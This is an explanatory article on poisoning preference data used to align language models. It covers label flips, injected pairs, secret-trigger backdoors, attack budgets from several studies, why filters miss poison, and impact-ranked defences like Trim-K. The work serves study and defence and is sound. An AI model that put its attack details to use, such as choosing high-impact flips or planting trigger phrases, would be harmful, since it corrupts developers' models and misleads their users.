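# Defending preference-based alignment against poisoned data: what robustness costs in model utility

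## What is preference poisoning, and what must a defence preserve?

Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a language model learns which answers people prefer. Developers train a model first on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally on comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Much of what users notice about a model, from its tone to its refusal of dangerous requests, depends on this last stage, so anyone who can alter some of the comparisons can alter the model. A defence has to reduce the influence of the attacker's comparisons while preserving the influence of the honest ones, even though the developer doesn't know which are which.

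### From comparisons to a trained model

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response the annotator preferred. A single label gives a direction but no size. To get a size, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that also serves to rate sports players from the results of their matches. It gives each response a score, the reward $r$, and makes the chance that people choose response A over response B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

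$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. The gap between the two scores is then $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 95% preference for A gives about 2.9. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the gap unchanged.

Two methods of training on such pairs dominate, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025). The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score. Training pushes the score of the preferred response $y_w$ above that of the rejected response $y_l$ by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the pairs. The language model then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often one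 called PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy (the model before preference training), and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference policy. Without this penalty, the model could drift towards text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or settle on a few high-scoring answers.

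Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model altogether. The RLHF objective has a known best solution: multiply the reference policy's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. Read backwards, that formula expresses the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that applies to the language model directly:

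$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}[\log \sigma(m)], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big)$$

This is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Here $\Delta(y)$ is the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for response $y$, which shows how far training has raised or lowered that response's probability. The quantity $m$ is the margin. It is positive when the model has moved towards the preferred response, relative to the reference policy, and negative when it has moved towards the rejected one. The gradient, which determines each training step, is

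$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta \, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(y_w|x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l|x)\big)\right]$$

The difference on the right directs the update to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the pair's weight in the update. At the start of training every margin is zero, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. Once the model fits a pair with a margin of 3, that pair's weight drops to about 0.05. A pair that contradicts the model, with a margin of −3, has a weight of about 0.95, roughly twenty times as much.

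This weighting makes sense for honestly labelled data. Training should concentrate on what the model gets wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could make the model degenerate. But a pair that contradicts the model gets the same weight whether the model is mistaken or somebody swapped the label. Swapping the label on a pair with a margin of 3 raises its weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and reverses the direction in which it pushes the model.

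In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained DPO models on poisoned pairs at several values of $\beta$. They found that poisoning was more effective when $\beta$ was lower, because a lower $\beta$ lets training move the model further from the reference policy.

### What attackers change, and what they want

An attacker can swap the preferred and rejected responses in an existing pair (a label flip) or add new pairs (an injection). The attack budget is the number of pairs (K) or the fraction of the dataset (ε) that the attacker can corrupt. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), an attacker who flips labels has to work with comparisons that other people wrote, and the effect of any one flip on the finished model is hard to predict. Injection lets the attacker choose the text,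 but it may take many new pairs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) examines how few added pairs would bring a model within a chosen distance of the attacker's target policy. By Yang and colleagues' summary, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

Some attacks aim only to make the model worse. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) puts much of the older work on label flipping in this class. Most research on poisoning preference data concerns targeted attacks, which aim at one particular change. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to promote or demote a chosen outcome. On a safety dataset of about 30,000 pairs, flipping 0.3% of the labels (roughly 90) gave a 100% success rate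 against the reward model, with minimal loss of test accuracy. They then trained a language model against poisoned reward models. It produced the attacker's chosen response 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5% flipped, compared with a baseline under 1%.

Those numbers are alarming, and probably near the top of the range. Wu and colleagues ran the language-model experiment only once, and they note that the dataset repeats many prompts and responses, so flips around one target reinforce each other. In two of their three simulated robot-control tasks, attacks with a 10% budget succeeded only a little over half the time.

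Some attacks take effect only when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated an annotator who added a secret word to some prompts and marked the more harmful response as the better one. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at ranking safe responses above harmful ones fell from 75% to 44% when the word was present. Without the word, accuracy held up even with 10% of the data poisoned. Making the behaviour persist through reinforcement learning took more poisoned data, about 5% for models of up to 13 billion parameters.

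Pathmanathan and colleagues got a triggered attack to work on DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data, about a tenth of the share needed against RLHF. The smaller share was enough because the attacker could choose which pairs to poison using a model already trained on the clean data. When they picked pairs at random, DPO also needed 4–5%. A comparable selection gave Rando and Tramèr's attacker almost no advantage against the reward model, so the training method does seem to matter somewhat. In theoretical work, however, Nika and colleagues found that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does, increasingly so as the attacker's target gets further from that policy. Their analysis covers simplified models in which fixed features of each response determine its probability. Which method is more robust in practice remains unsettled.

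Other attacks have no trigger and are always active. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that these need much more poisoned data than attacks with a trigger. To make a model more harmful in general, even well-chosen label flips had to cover 25% of the data to match the effect of random flips at 50%.

Yet an always-active attack can also succeed with little poisoned data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) injected pairs that favoured responses mentioning a particular company or group in a positive or negative light. These pairs amounted to 1–5% of the data. In one of their two datasets, a reward model trained on clean data ranked such responses above the annotators' original choices 22% of the time, while one trained on poisoned data did so 88% of the time. Both models were 71.8% accurate on ordinary held-out pairs.

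Budgets probably vary this much because attacks face different amounts of opposing honest data. Thousands of honest pairs in a safety dataset favour harmless answers, so an attacker who wants a generally harmful model must outweigh them. Few honest pairs bear on whether to praise a soft drink, and none contains the attacker's secret word.

### Who could supply the pairs

The obvious way to poison preference data is through annotators. Wu and colleagues note that an attacker could sign up on a crowdworking platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, pay existing annotators, create fake accounts, or infect a user's device with software that submits false comparisons. Each method takes money or effort, so it makes sense to analyse attacks by budget.

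Publishers of open datasets have more freedom, since they can write the prompt and both responses. Developers commonly reuse public datasets because collecting comparisons is expensive. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) observe in *PoisonBench* that a model's owner usually lacks the full history of its preference data.

Users are a third source. OpenAI confirmed in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an April 2025 update to the model behind ChatGPT used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as one of its reward signals. Chatbots that show two answers side by side collect preference pairs directly. Users normally vote on text the model wrote, which limits the attack but doesn't rule it out. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in a model using only prompts and votes.

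Developers cannot check a label against a correct answer in any of these cases, because preferences are subjective. A poisoned label may look like an unusual but sincere opinion.

### Why random noise is a different problem

Honest annotators also make mistakes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 1,013 of the 28,264 pairs (3.58%) in HelpSteer, a public dataset with human labels, as probably wrong. That is more than ten times the share of labels that Wu and colleagues needed to flip. Random noise means errors like these, which occur by chance and are not chosen for their effect. They tend to be more common on ambiguous prompts.

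The 70% example shows why models tolerate so much random label noise. If 40% of all labels are swapped at random, the observed preference for A becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.16, but A still has the higher reward. The gap disappears only when the swap rate reaches 50%.

Experiments agree fairly well with the arithmetic. They measure win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowers the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase can lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tested DPO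 on a small model with 40% of labels flipped at random, and the trained model still won 62% of comparisons against the model it started from. The two studies differ somewhat on whether the pattern of the noise matters. The 2024 study found no significant difference between three types of noise, while in the 2026 study the win rate at 40% noise dropped to about 56% when the flips fell mostly on pairs with similar scores.

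An attacker concentrates errors on a chosen target. Suppose 100 comparisons in a dataset of 30,000 bear on one question, and 70 of them favour A. Flipping 21 of the 70 leaves A behind, 49 to 51, but changes only 0.07% of the dataset. The overall noise rate and any average over all the pairs barely move. So evidence that a method copes with 40% random noise does not show that it copes with a 1% targeted attack. Noise experiments also measure win rate, which covers a model's answers in general, whereas attack experiments measure how often the attacker gets the intended result.

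### The two aims of a defence, and how to measure them

According to the 2026 survey, a defence must reduce the effect of the poisoned data and preserve the model's utility. Utility here means how well the trained model satisfies honest preferences. A defence may remove suspect pairs (filtering), keep them with less influence (down-weighting), or change the training method.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, state the two jobs precisely for DPO. Their defender sees only the possibly corrupted dataset and an upper limit K on the number of flips. The standard of comparison is the model that plain DPO would have produced from the full dataset with honest labels. Write $F$ for that clean loss, $F_D$ for the loss that the defence would minimise if all labels were honest, and $\tilde{F}_D$ for the loss that it minimises on the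 attacked data. Then

$$\nabla \tilde{F}_D - \nabla F = \big(\nabla F_D - \nabla F\big) + \big(\nabla \tilde{F}_D - \nabla F_D\big)$$

The first bracket is the distortion that the defence itself causes. It produces the clean-data cost, which is how much worse the defence makes the model when no data is poisoned. The second bracket is the surviving attack effect, the influence that poisoned pairs still have after the defence is applied. With no defence, the first bracket is zero and the attack has its full effect. Discarding every pair would eliminate the surviving attack effect, but it would also leave no data for preference training.

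Researchers use several measures for the two sides of this account.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success rate | How often the model does what the attacker wanted | Each study defines success for its own attack |
| Held-out preference accuracy | Share of honest pairs, kept out of training, that the model ranks as the annotators did | Can stay level while a targeted attack succeeds |
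| Win rate | How often a human or a language model prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's | Depends on the judge and the baseline |
| Average reward | Mean score that a reward model gives to the answers | Misleading if that reward model also learned from poisoned pairs |
| Candidate-set KL | Distance between the model's choices and those of a model trained by plain DPO on clean data | Needs a clean-trained model for comparison |

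It helps to measure attack success relative to a clean model. Fu and colleagues take the rate at which a poisoned model mentions the attacker's chosen name when the trigger is present, and subtract the rate for a clean model. They also report a stealthiness score, which is 100% when the poisoned model behaves exactly like the clean one without the trigger. They poisoned 3% of a dataset and trained 22 models on it. Average attack success ranged from under 1 to 82 percentage points, while stealthiness stayed above 97% for all but one model. A defence tested on one model may therefore look good only because the attack had little effect on that model to begin with.

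Candidate-set KL, the least familiar of the measures, compares the probabilities that the defended model and a clean-trained model give to a fixed list of candidate responses. It is the sum of $p \ln(p/q)$ over the list, where $p$ is the defended model's probability for a response and $q$ is the clean-trained model's. If the clean-trained model splits 70/30 between two responses and the defended model splits 60/40, the distance is about 0.02. If the defended model reverses the preference to 30/70, it is about 0.34. A developer facing a real attack has no clean-trained model to compare against, so this measure is only usable in experiments where the researchers planted the poison themselves.

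Distance from the clean-trained model is also an imperfect measure of utility. Honest data contains errors, and a filter that removed only mistaken labels would increase this distance while improving the model. This is a reason to report win rate or held-out accuracy alongside the distance, and to state which measure a claim about "utility" relies on.

The two aims conflict because an attacker who can poison only a few pairs needs each one to change the model a lot, and so does an honest annotator who is correcting a serious mistake or recording a preference that few other pairs express. A rule that limits how much any such pair can change the model therefore restricts both. The developer accepts some loss of utility from this limit in every training run, attacked or not, but gets protection only when someone has poisoned the data, which the usual checks may never reveal.

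## Why is it hard to tell poisoned pairs from honest ones?

If a developer could recognise the poisoned pairs, deleting them would stop the attack without reducing the model's utility. Filters approximate this by computing a score for every pair, chosen so that poison should score higher than honest data, and removing the pairs above a threshold. Many of these scores come from work on image classifiers, where a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" is plainly a mistake. Preference data contains few plain mistakes, so a filter works only if poison differs from honest data in some other detectable way.

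A filter's detection rate is the share of poisoned pairs it removes, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest pairs it removes. Lowering the score threshold for removal raises both rates. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned pair scores higher than a random honest one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

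### High training loss

The training loss on a pair measures how badly the model fits its label. A DPO pair with a margin of 3 has a loss of 0.05, and swapping its label raises the loss to 3.05. If most of the data is honest and the attacker only flips labels, the flipped pairs should be among those with the highest loss.

Poisoned pairs often don't have unusually high loss. The model that computes the losses has usually trained on the poisoned pairs too, and when many flipped labels favour the same outcome, the model can learn them, after which their loss is low. Flipping a label also raises the loss substantially only where the model already had a clear preference. On a pair with a margin of 0.1, the flip raises the loss from 0.64 to 0.74, far below the loss when an honest annotator mislabels an easy pair.

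In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested a loss filter against their own attack, which flipped 0.3% of the labels used to train a safety reward model based on LLaMA-7B. They trained a reward model, removed the pairs with the highest loss, and retrained on the rest. The attack remained almost 100% effective, even though they favored the defender by removing 1.5 times as many pairs as the true attack budget, which a real developer would not know.

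A loss filter can also weaken an attack while making the model's answers more harmful. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset so that a language model would write longer answers, which cost more when a provider charges by length. The poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's on 73.1% of prompts. Removing the 5% of pairs with the highest loss lowered this to 65.3%, and about three-fifths of the increase in average length remained. The share of answers that an automated classifier rated harmful rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, compared with 7.4% for the clean model.

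The filter probably removed honest safety comparisons that were difficult for the reward model, although it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the filter alone without a run on clean data. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons went back up to 69.9%, the same as the clean reward model's, so a developer who checked only that number would have thought the filter had worked.

To test loss filtering, Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a DPO model on data with 5% poison and removed the 10% of pairs with the highest loss. This missed most of the poison, whether they had picked the poisoned pairs at random or for their effect. Removing low-loss pairs instead caught 60% of the poison in one version of the attack, but did poorly against the other two. A developer who doesn't know the attack therefore doesn't know whether to remove high-loss or low-loss pairs, and removing both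 discards twice as much data.

### Unusual internal representations

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and inputs that the network processes similarly get similar lists. Spectral filters find the direction in which a dataset's embeddings vary most and remove the examples furthest along it. This works on some poisoned image classifiers because the network relies so heavily on the attacker's trigger that the embeddings of the poisoned examples separate from the rest.

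Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in a language model. They poisoned 5% of the data using a trigger, which was enough for the attack to succeed, and checked each of the model's last two layers. They also grouped pairs by the gradients they produced, since earlier work on images had found that effective poison forms small clusters. A few clusters consisted mostly of poison, but each held only one to five pairs, out of over 2,000 poisoned pairs in the dataset.

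Poisoned pairs may be hard to tell from honest ones because preference pairs differ in so many ways (topic, length, tone, the kind of request) that a shared trigger accounts for little of the variation. Label flips leave even less of a trace, because they change only the order of two ordinary responses. When Wu and colleagues applied a spectral filter to their flipped safety data, it had no significant effect on the attack. The filter also did little in most of their other experiments.

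Injected pairs may be hard to find even though they contain the attacker's own text. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model rewrite the annotators' preferred responses to mention a company or group. The rewritten responses stayed very similar to the originals in both meaning and wording, so the researchers conclude that anomaly detection or clustering could not easily remove the injected pairs.

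That argument is based on similarity rather than on running a detector, and some of their own measurements show differences between poisoned and honest responses. When they compared word frequencies, the poisoned responses were further from the preferred ones than the rejected responses were in both datasets, and about three times as far in the Reddit data. In the other dataset, the poisoned response was longer than the original about 77% of the time. A developer who counted unusually frequent names among the preferred responses might well notice several thousand favourable mentions of one soft drink. The same check would not help against an attack without a recurring name or phrase.

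Because their filters had failed to find the flipped labels, Wu and colleagues also tested ALIBI, a method that doesn't need to find them. It adds random noise to the labels before training, then uses Bayes' rule to correct for that noise. The noise limits how much the trained model can depend on any single label, a property known as differential privacy. ALIBI was entirely ineffective against the attack on the safety reward model. This may be because the attack used about 90 flips that all pushed the model in the same direction, and limiting each label's influence does little against a group that size.

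ALIBI did better elsewhere. On product recommendations with 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the success rate from 100% to about 60% for attacks that promoted a product and about 40% for attacks that demoted one. It also helped considerably in two of three simulated robot-control tasks and was the most consistent defence on Atari games. The contrast with the safety experiment shows that a defence's success in one domain is weak evidence that it will work in another. But Wu and colleagues ran the safety experiment only once, on a model that is now old, so it doesn't show that these methods fail on every language model.

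### Low rewards and second opinions

Another approach is to train a reward model on data the developer trusts and use it to score the pairs. If the preferred response gets a very low reward, or a lower reward than the rejected response, somebody may have tampered with the pair.

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works on image generators. Their attack, BadReward, poisoned 2% of the preference data so that prompts containing a certain phrase would produce images with a chosen feature, such as a bald man when the prompt mentioned a CEO. In the most successful cases, the feature appeared in 97% of the images. The poisoned training images look normal to people, but the network that extracts features for the reward model represents them as if they contained the attacker's feature. Since the prompt never asked for that feature, a clean reward model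 ought to give these images low scores.

Duan and colleagues tested six detectors, setting each threshold on honest pairs that they had kept out of training.

| What the detector measures | AUROC | Poison caught at 1% false positives | Poison caught at 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred image: distance from typical embeddings | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred image: how easily random splits isolate its embedding | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
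| Difference between the two images: distance from typical values | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the two images: how easily random splits isolate it | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for the preferred image | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Small or negative gap between the two rewards | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

Removing 5% of the data at random would catch 5% of the poison, so several of these detectors did no better than chance. AUROC can also mislead. Of the two reward detectors, the reward gap has the higher AUROC, at 0.670, but it caught only 4.5% of the poison at a 5% false-positive rate, slightly less than random removal would have. AUROC reflects the whole range of scores, so a small average difference between poison and honest data in the middle of that range is enough to raise it. A filter removes only the pairs with the most extreme scores, and very little of the poison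 was among them.

The best detector measured how far the preferred image's embedding lay from those of honest images. Even its result may overstate how well it finds poisoned images. Duan and colleagues point out that their poisoned images came from one image generator and the honest ones from 18, so the detector may partly have responded to the difference in generators.

A more direct check is to get a second opinion on which response is better and remove the pairs where it disagrees with the label. This should work best against label flips, because a flip often marks the worse response as preferred. But honest labels often fail the check too, since people sincerely disagree. One of Baumgärtner and colleagues' clean reward models agreed with only 71.8% of the annotators' labels on new pairs. Suppose a developer used this model to check 100,000 pairs, 1,000 of them with flipped labels. If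 the flips fell on typical pairs, the filter would catch about 718 of them but also discard nearly 28,000 honest pairs.

### Poison with correct labels

Comparing labels with a judge's choices doesn't help detect poisoned pairs whose labels are correct. Duan and colleagues showed people 120 poisoned pairs, with three annotators for each. The annotators chose the image the attacker wanted them to choose in 91.7% of pairs, because it was the better picture for the prompt. When asked to look for anything anomalous, they flagged one of the 120 pairs. The study is small, but it suggests that relabeling the pairs would leave most of the poisoned labels unchanged.

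In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) did something similar with models that answer questions about images. They used DPO to train the models on pairs in which the preferred answer correctly described the picture and the rejected answer did not. The attacker changed only the pixels of some images, too slightly for people to notice. With 2% of the data poisoned, a two-billion-parameter model described red traffic lights as green in 98% of test images. It still described green lights correctly 97% of the time, and its scores on two general visual question answering tests hardly changed.

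Jian and Yang also attacked the same model by flipping labels, at the same budgets. In the traffic-light task, the flips succeeded 98.5% of the time. In the other two tasks (confusing the colours of cars and confusing two politicians), the two attacks' success rates were within about four percentage points of each other, and the attack with correct labels did slightly better on the cars. The attacker therefore lost very little effectiveness by avoiding wrong labels. Random changes to the pixels had almost no effect, so disturbing the images in just any way would not have produced the same result. The attacker needs access to the model's weights before preference training, which is realistic when a developer starts from an openly published model.

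Both attacks depend on changes to pixels that people can't see. Text has no exact equivalent, because readers can see every changed word. The nearest thing is a well-written response with a slant that an honest person might share. Baumgärtner and colleagues' injected pairs come close to this. In the largest group, the attacker's response was marked as better than one that annotators had originally rejected. On Reddit pairs of this kind, a reward model trained on clean data agreed with the attacker 80% of the time but with honest labels only 73% of the time, so by that measure the poisoned labels looked more reliable than the honest ones.

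Inspecting the finished model's output has a similar limitation. Duan and colleagues passed images from their poisoned models through two safety filters. When the attacker's feature was blood, one filter cut the share of all images that showed blood and got through from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three-quarters of all images in the process. For the other five features, neither filter lowered the share by more than three percentage points. One of those features was a strawberry that appeared whenever someone asked for fruit, which is harmless content that safety filters aren't designed to block.

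### What a filter catches and what it discards

Detection rates are less reassuring than they sound because honest pairs vastly outnumber poisoned ones. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, the better of the two reward detectors at a 5% false-positive rate would catch 8.6% of the poisoned pairs, or 86. It would also discard 5% of the 99,000 honest pairs, or 4,950. Its precision, the share of removed pairs that are poisoned, would be 86 out of 5,036, or 1.7%. The poisoned share of the dataset would fall from 1.00% to 0.96%.

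The table repeats the calculation for the best detector in Duan and colleagues' tests and for two imaginary ones that are much better.

| Filter | Poisons caught | Honest pairs discarded | Precision | Poisons left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low reward (8.6% caught, 5% false positives) | 86 | 4,950 | 1.7% | 914 |
| Embedding distance (23.8% caught, 5% false positives) | 238 | 4,950 | 4.6% | 762 |
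| Imaginary (90% caught, 1% false positives) | 900 | 990 | 47.6% | 100 |
| Imaginary (99% caught, 0.1% false positives) | 990 | 99 | 90.9% | 10 |

A filter that caught 90% of the poisoned pairs at a 1% false-positive rate would be far better than anything Duan and colleagues found, but more than half the pairs it removed would still be honest. The 100 poisoned pairs it missed would slightly outnumber the flips Wu and colleagues needed for complete success, although their dataset was less than a third of this size. The possible damage would depend on which poisoned pairs remained. If the filter mainly caught the crude ones, the rest could be the most effective part of the attack, which is one reason some defences rank pairs by their possible impact rather than by how odd they look.

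Precision falls as poison gets rarer. If the dataset had 100 poisons instead of 1,000, the same 90% filter would remove 90 of them along with 999 honest pairs, a precision of 8.3%. With no poison at all, it would remove 1,000 honest pairs, and the developer could not tell from its output that they were honest.

The false-positive rate can also be a misleading measure of how much a filter harms training on clean data. Losing 1% of the honest pairs at random would probably do little harm, but filters selectively discard those with high loss, unusual content or labels that a judge disputes. The rise in harmful answers that Wang and colleagues reported suggests that some of those pairs matter a good deal.

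### Does an attacker need a share of the data or a number of pairs?

The share of poisoned pairs a filter must catch depends on how many have to get through for the attack to work. If that number grows in proportion to the dataset, the filter's task is the same at every scale. If it stays nearly constant, a larger dataset gives the developer no extra protection, and the filter must catch a larger share of whatever the attacker supplies.

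Theory and experiment give different impressions of how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs. In Nika and colleagues' analysis, the number grows in proportion to the dataset, but their attacker wants to bring the whole model close to a target policy. If a developer adds a million pairs about cooking and programming, few of them will hinder an attacker who only wants to change how the model describes one company.

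Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned two datasets, which allows a rough comparison across dataset sizes. They injected 2,000 pairs into a dataset of about 44,000 and 3,500 pairs into one of about 349,000. The reward models then ranked the attacker's responses above the annotators' original choices 88% of the time in the smaller dataset and 90% in the larger. The larger dataset was eight times the size, but less than twice as many injected pairs produced a similar rate.

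This is far from proof that the number is constant. The larger dataset was easier to attack in one respect, because even a clean reward model preferred the attacker's responses 65% of the time there, compared with 22% in the smaller one. But when Baumgärtner and colleagues used fewer poisoned pairs, the larger dataset held up somewhat better. That rate was 79% with 2,000 injected pairs in the larger dataset and 86% with 1,000 in the smaller one. A proper test would keep the attack and data source the same and vary only the amount of honest data.

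The difference matters because an attacker's supply of poison may grow with the dataset. Suppose an attacker controls 1% of the annotators, and so 1% of the pairs. The table shows the share of this poison that a filter would have to catch if the attack works once surviving poison reaches 0.2% of the original dataset, and the share if it works once 200 poisoned pairs survive. The second threshold is close to the number of poisoned pairs, about 212, in the 0.5% attack by Pathmanathan and colleagues.

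| Pairs in the dataset | Poisoned pairs (1%) | Must catch if the attack needs 0.2% | Must catch if the attack needs 200 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | More than 80% | None, the attack is too small |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | More than 80% | More than 80% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | More than 80% | More than 98% |

An attacker who knows that 200 pairs are enough could also supply only slightly more than that, to be harder to find. In a dataset of a million pairs, the hypothetical filter with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 180 of 200 poisoned pairs. That would probably stop the attack, but the developer would have to discard nearly 10,000 honest pairs, about 56 for each poisoned pair the filter caught.

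## What is gained and lost by removing or down-weighting the riskiest pairs?

A developer who can't tell which pairs an attacker flipped may still be able to calculate how much damage flipping each pair could do. Yang and colleagues show that this is possible for one simple class of models. Their defences rank the pairs by possible damage, then remove or down-weight the ones at the top. The developer doesn't have to detect the flipped pairs, but many of the top-ranked pairs are honest, and they may be more useful for training than most.

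### How far one flip can shift training

The models are log-linear policies. A fixed function $\psi$ turns each prompt and response into a vector of features with norm at most 1. Training adjusts only a vector of weights, $\theta$, and the model's probability for a response is proportional to $e^{\theta \cdot \psi(x,y)}$. This is a considerable simplification, because a real language model also learns its features, but it makes the effect of a flip easy to work out.

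Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO gradient from a pair with margin $m$ is then $-\beta\sigma(-m)\,v$. Flipping the label reverses the signs of both $m$ and $v$, which turns the gradient into $\beta\sigma(m)\,v$. The change is

$$\beta\sigma(m)\,v + \beta\sigma(-m)\,v = \beta v$$

because $\sigma(m)$ and $\sigma(-m)$ always add up to 1. For the pair with a margin of 3 described earlier, these weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and at a margin of zero both are 0.5. Since the sum is the same in either case, a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues derive a similar result for reward models that compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed features, so the idea isn't limited to DPO.

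The length of the shift, $s = \beta\|v\|$, is the pair's impact score, which lies between 0 and $2\beta$. Swapping the two responses reverses $v$ but doesn't change its length, so an attacker who only flips labels can't lower a pair's score. A high score means the two responses have very different features, perhaps because one is a recipe and the other a joke. The score doesn't measure how suspicious the pair looks or how much better the preferred response is.

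### Trim-K, Soft-Trim-K and regularisation

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest impact scores and runs plain DPO on the rest. K is the developer's upper limit on the number of flips. The developer ranks the pairs once, before training, which takes little computation when the features are fixed.

Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top K less weight. If $r$ is a pair's rank, with 1 for the highest score, its weight is

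$$w = e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau} \quad \text{for } r \le K$$

and pairs below the cutoff keep a weight of 1. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights fall towards the top of the ranking. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues use K = 48,000 and $\tau$ = 20,000. The top pair then has a weight of 0.09, the 24,000th has 0.30, and the last pair inside the cutoff has almost 1. Together, the top 48,000 pairs keep about 38% of their normal weight. A smaller $\tau$ brings the method closer to Trim-K, and a larger one brings it closer to plain DPO.

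Each method also has a regularised version, which adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ to the loss, where $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's weights. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference policy, more strongly the further it has moved. DPO's $\beta$ has a similar purpose but acts through the preference pairs. The penalty doesn't depend on the data, so label flips can't reverse it, but it opposes updates from honest pairs as much as those from poisoned ones.

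### Clean-data cost plus surviving attack effect

A defence's total error is the gap between its training gradient and that of plain DPO on honest data. For Trim-K, let $G$ be the $N-K$ pairs that it keeps, $T$ the K pairs that it removes, and $A$ the pairs that the attacker flipped. With $F_G$ for Trim-K's loss on honest labels and $\tilde{F}_G$ for its loss on the attacked data, the earlier split becomes

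$$\nabla \tilde{F}_G - \nabla F = \big(\nabla F_G - \nabla F\big) + \frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i \in A \cap G} \beta v_i$$

The sum on the right is the surviving attack effect. Only flips among the kept pairs contribute to it. There are at most K such flips, and none has a score above the cutoff $\delta$, the highest score among the kept pairs. The surviving effect is therefore at most $K\delta/(N-K)$.

The bracket produces the clean-data cost. Removing pairs takes away their gradients and also makes each kept pair count for slightly more, because the average now covers $N-K$ pairs instead of $N$:

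$$\nabla F_G - \nabla F = \frac{K}{N(N-K)}\sum_{i \in G} g_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in T} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient from pair $i$ with its honest label. Its length is at most the pair's impact score, since the weight $\sigma(-m)$ never exceeds 1. Replacing each gradient with its largest possible length gives the full bound, with $s_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th highest score:

$$\text{total error} \le \underbrace{\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{clean-data cost}} + \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack effect}}$$

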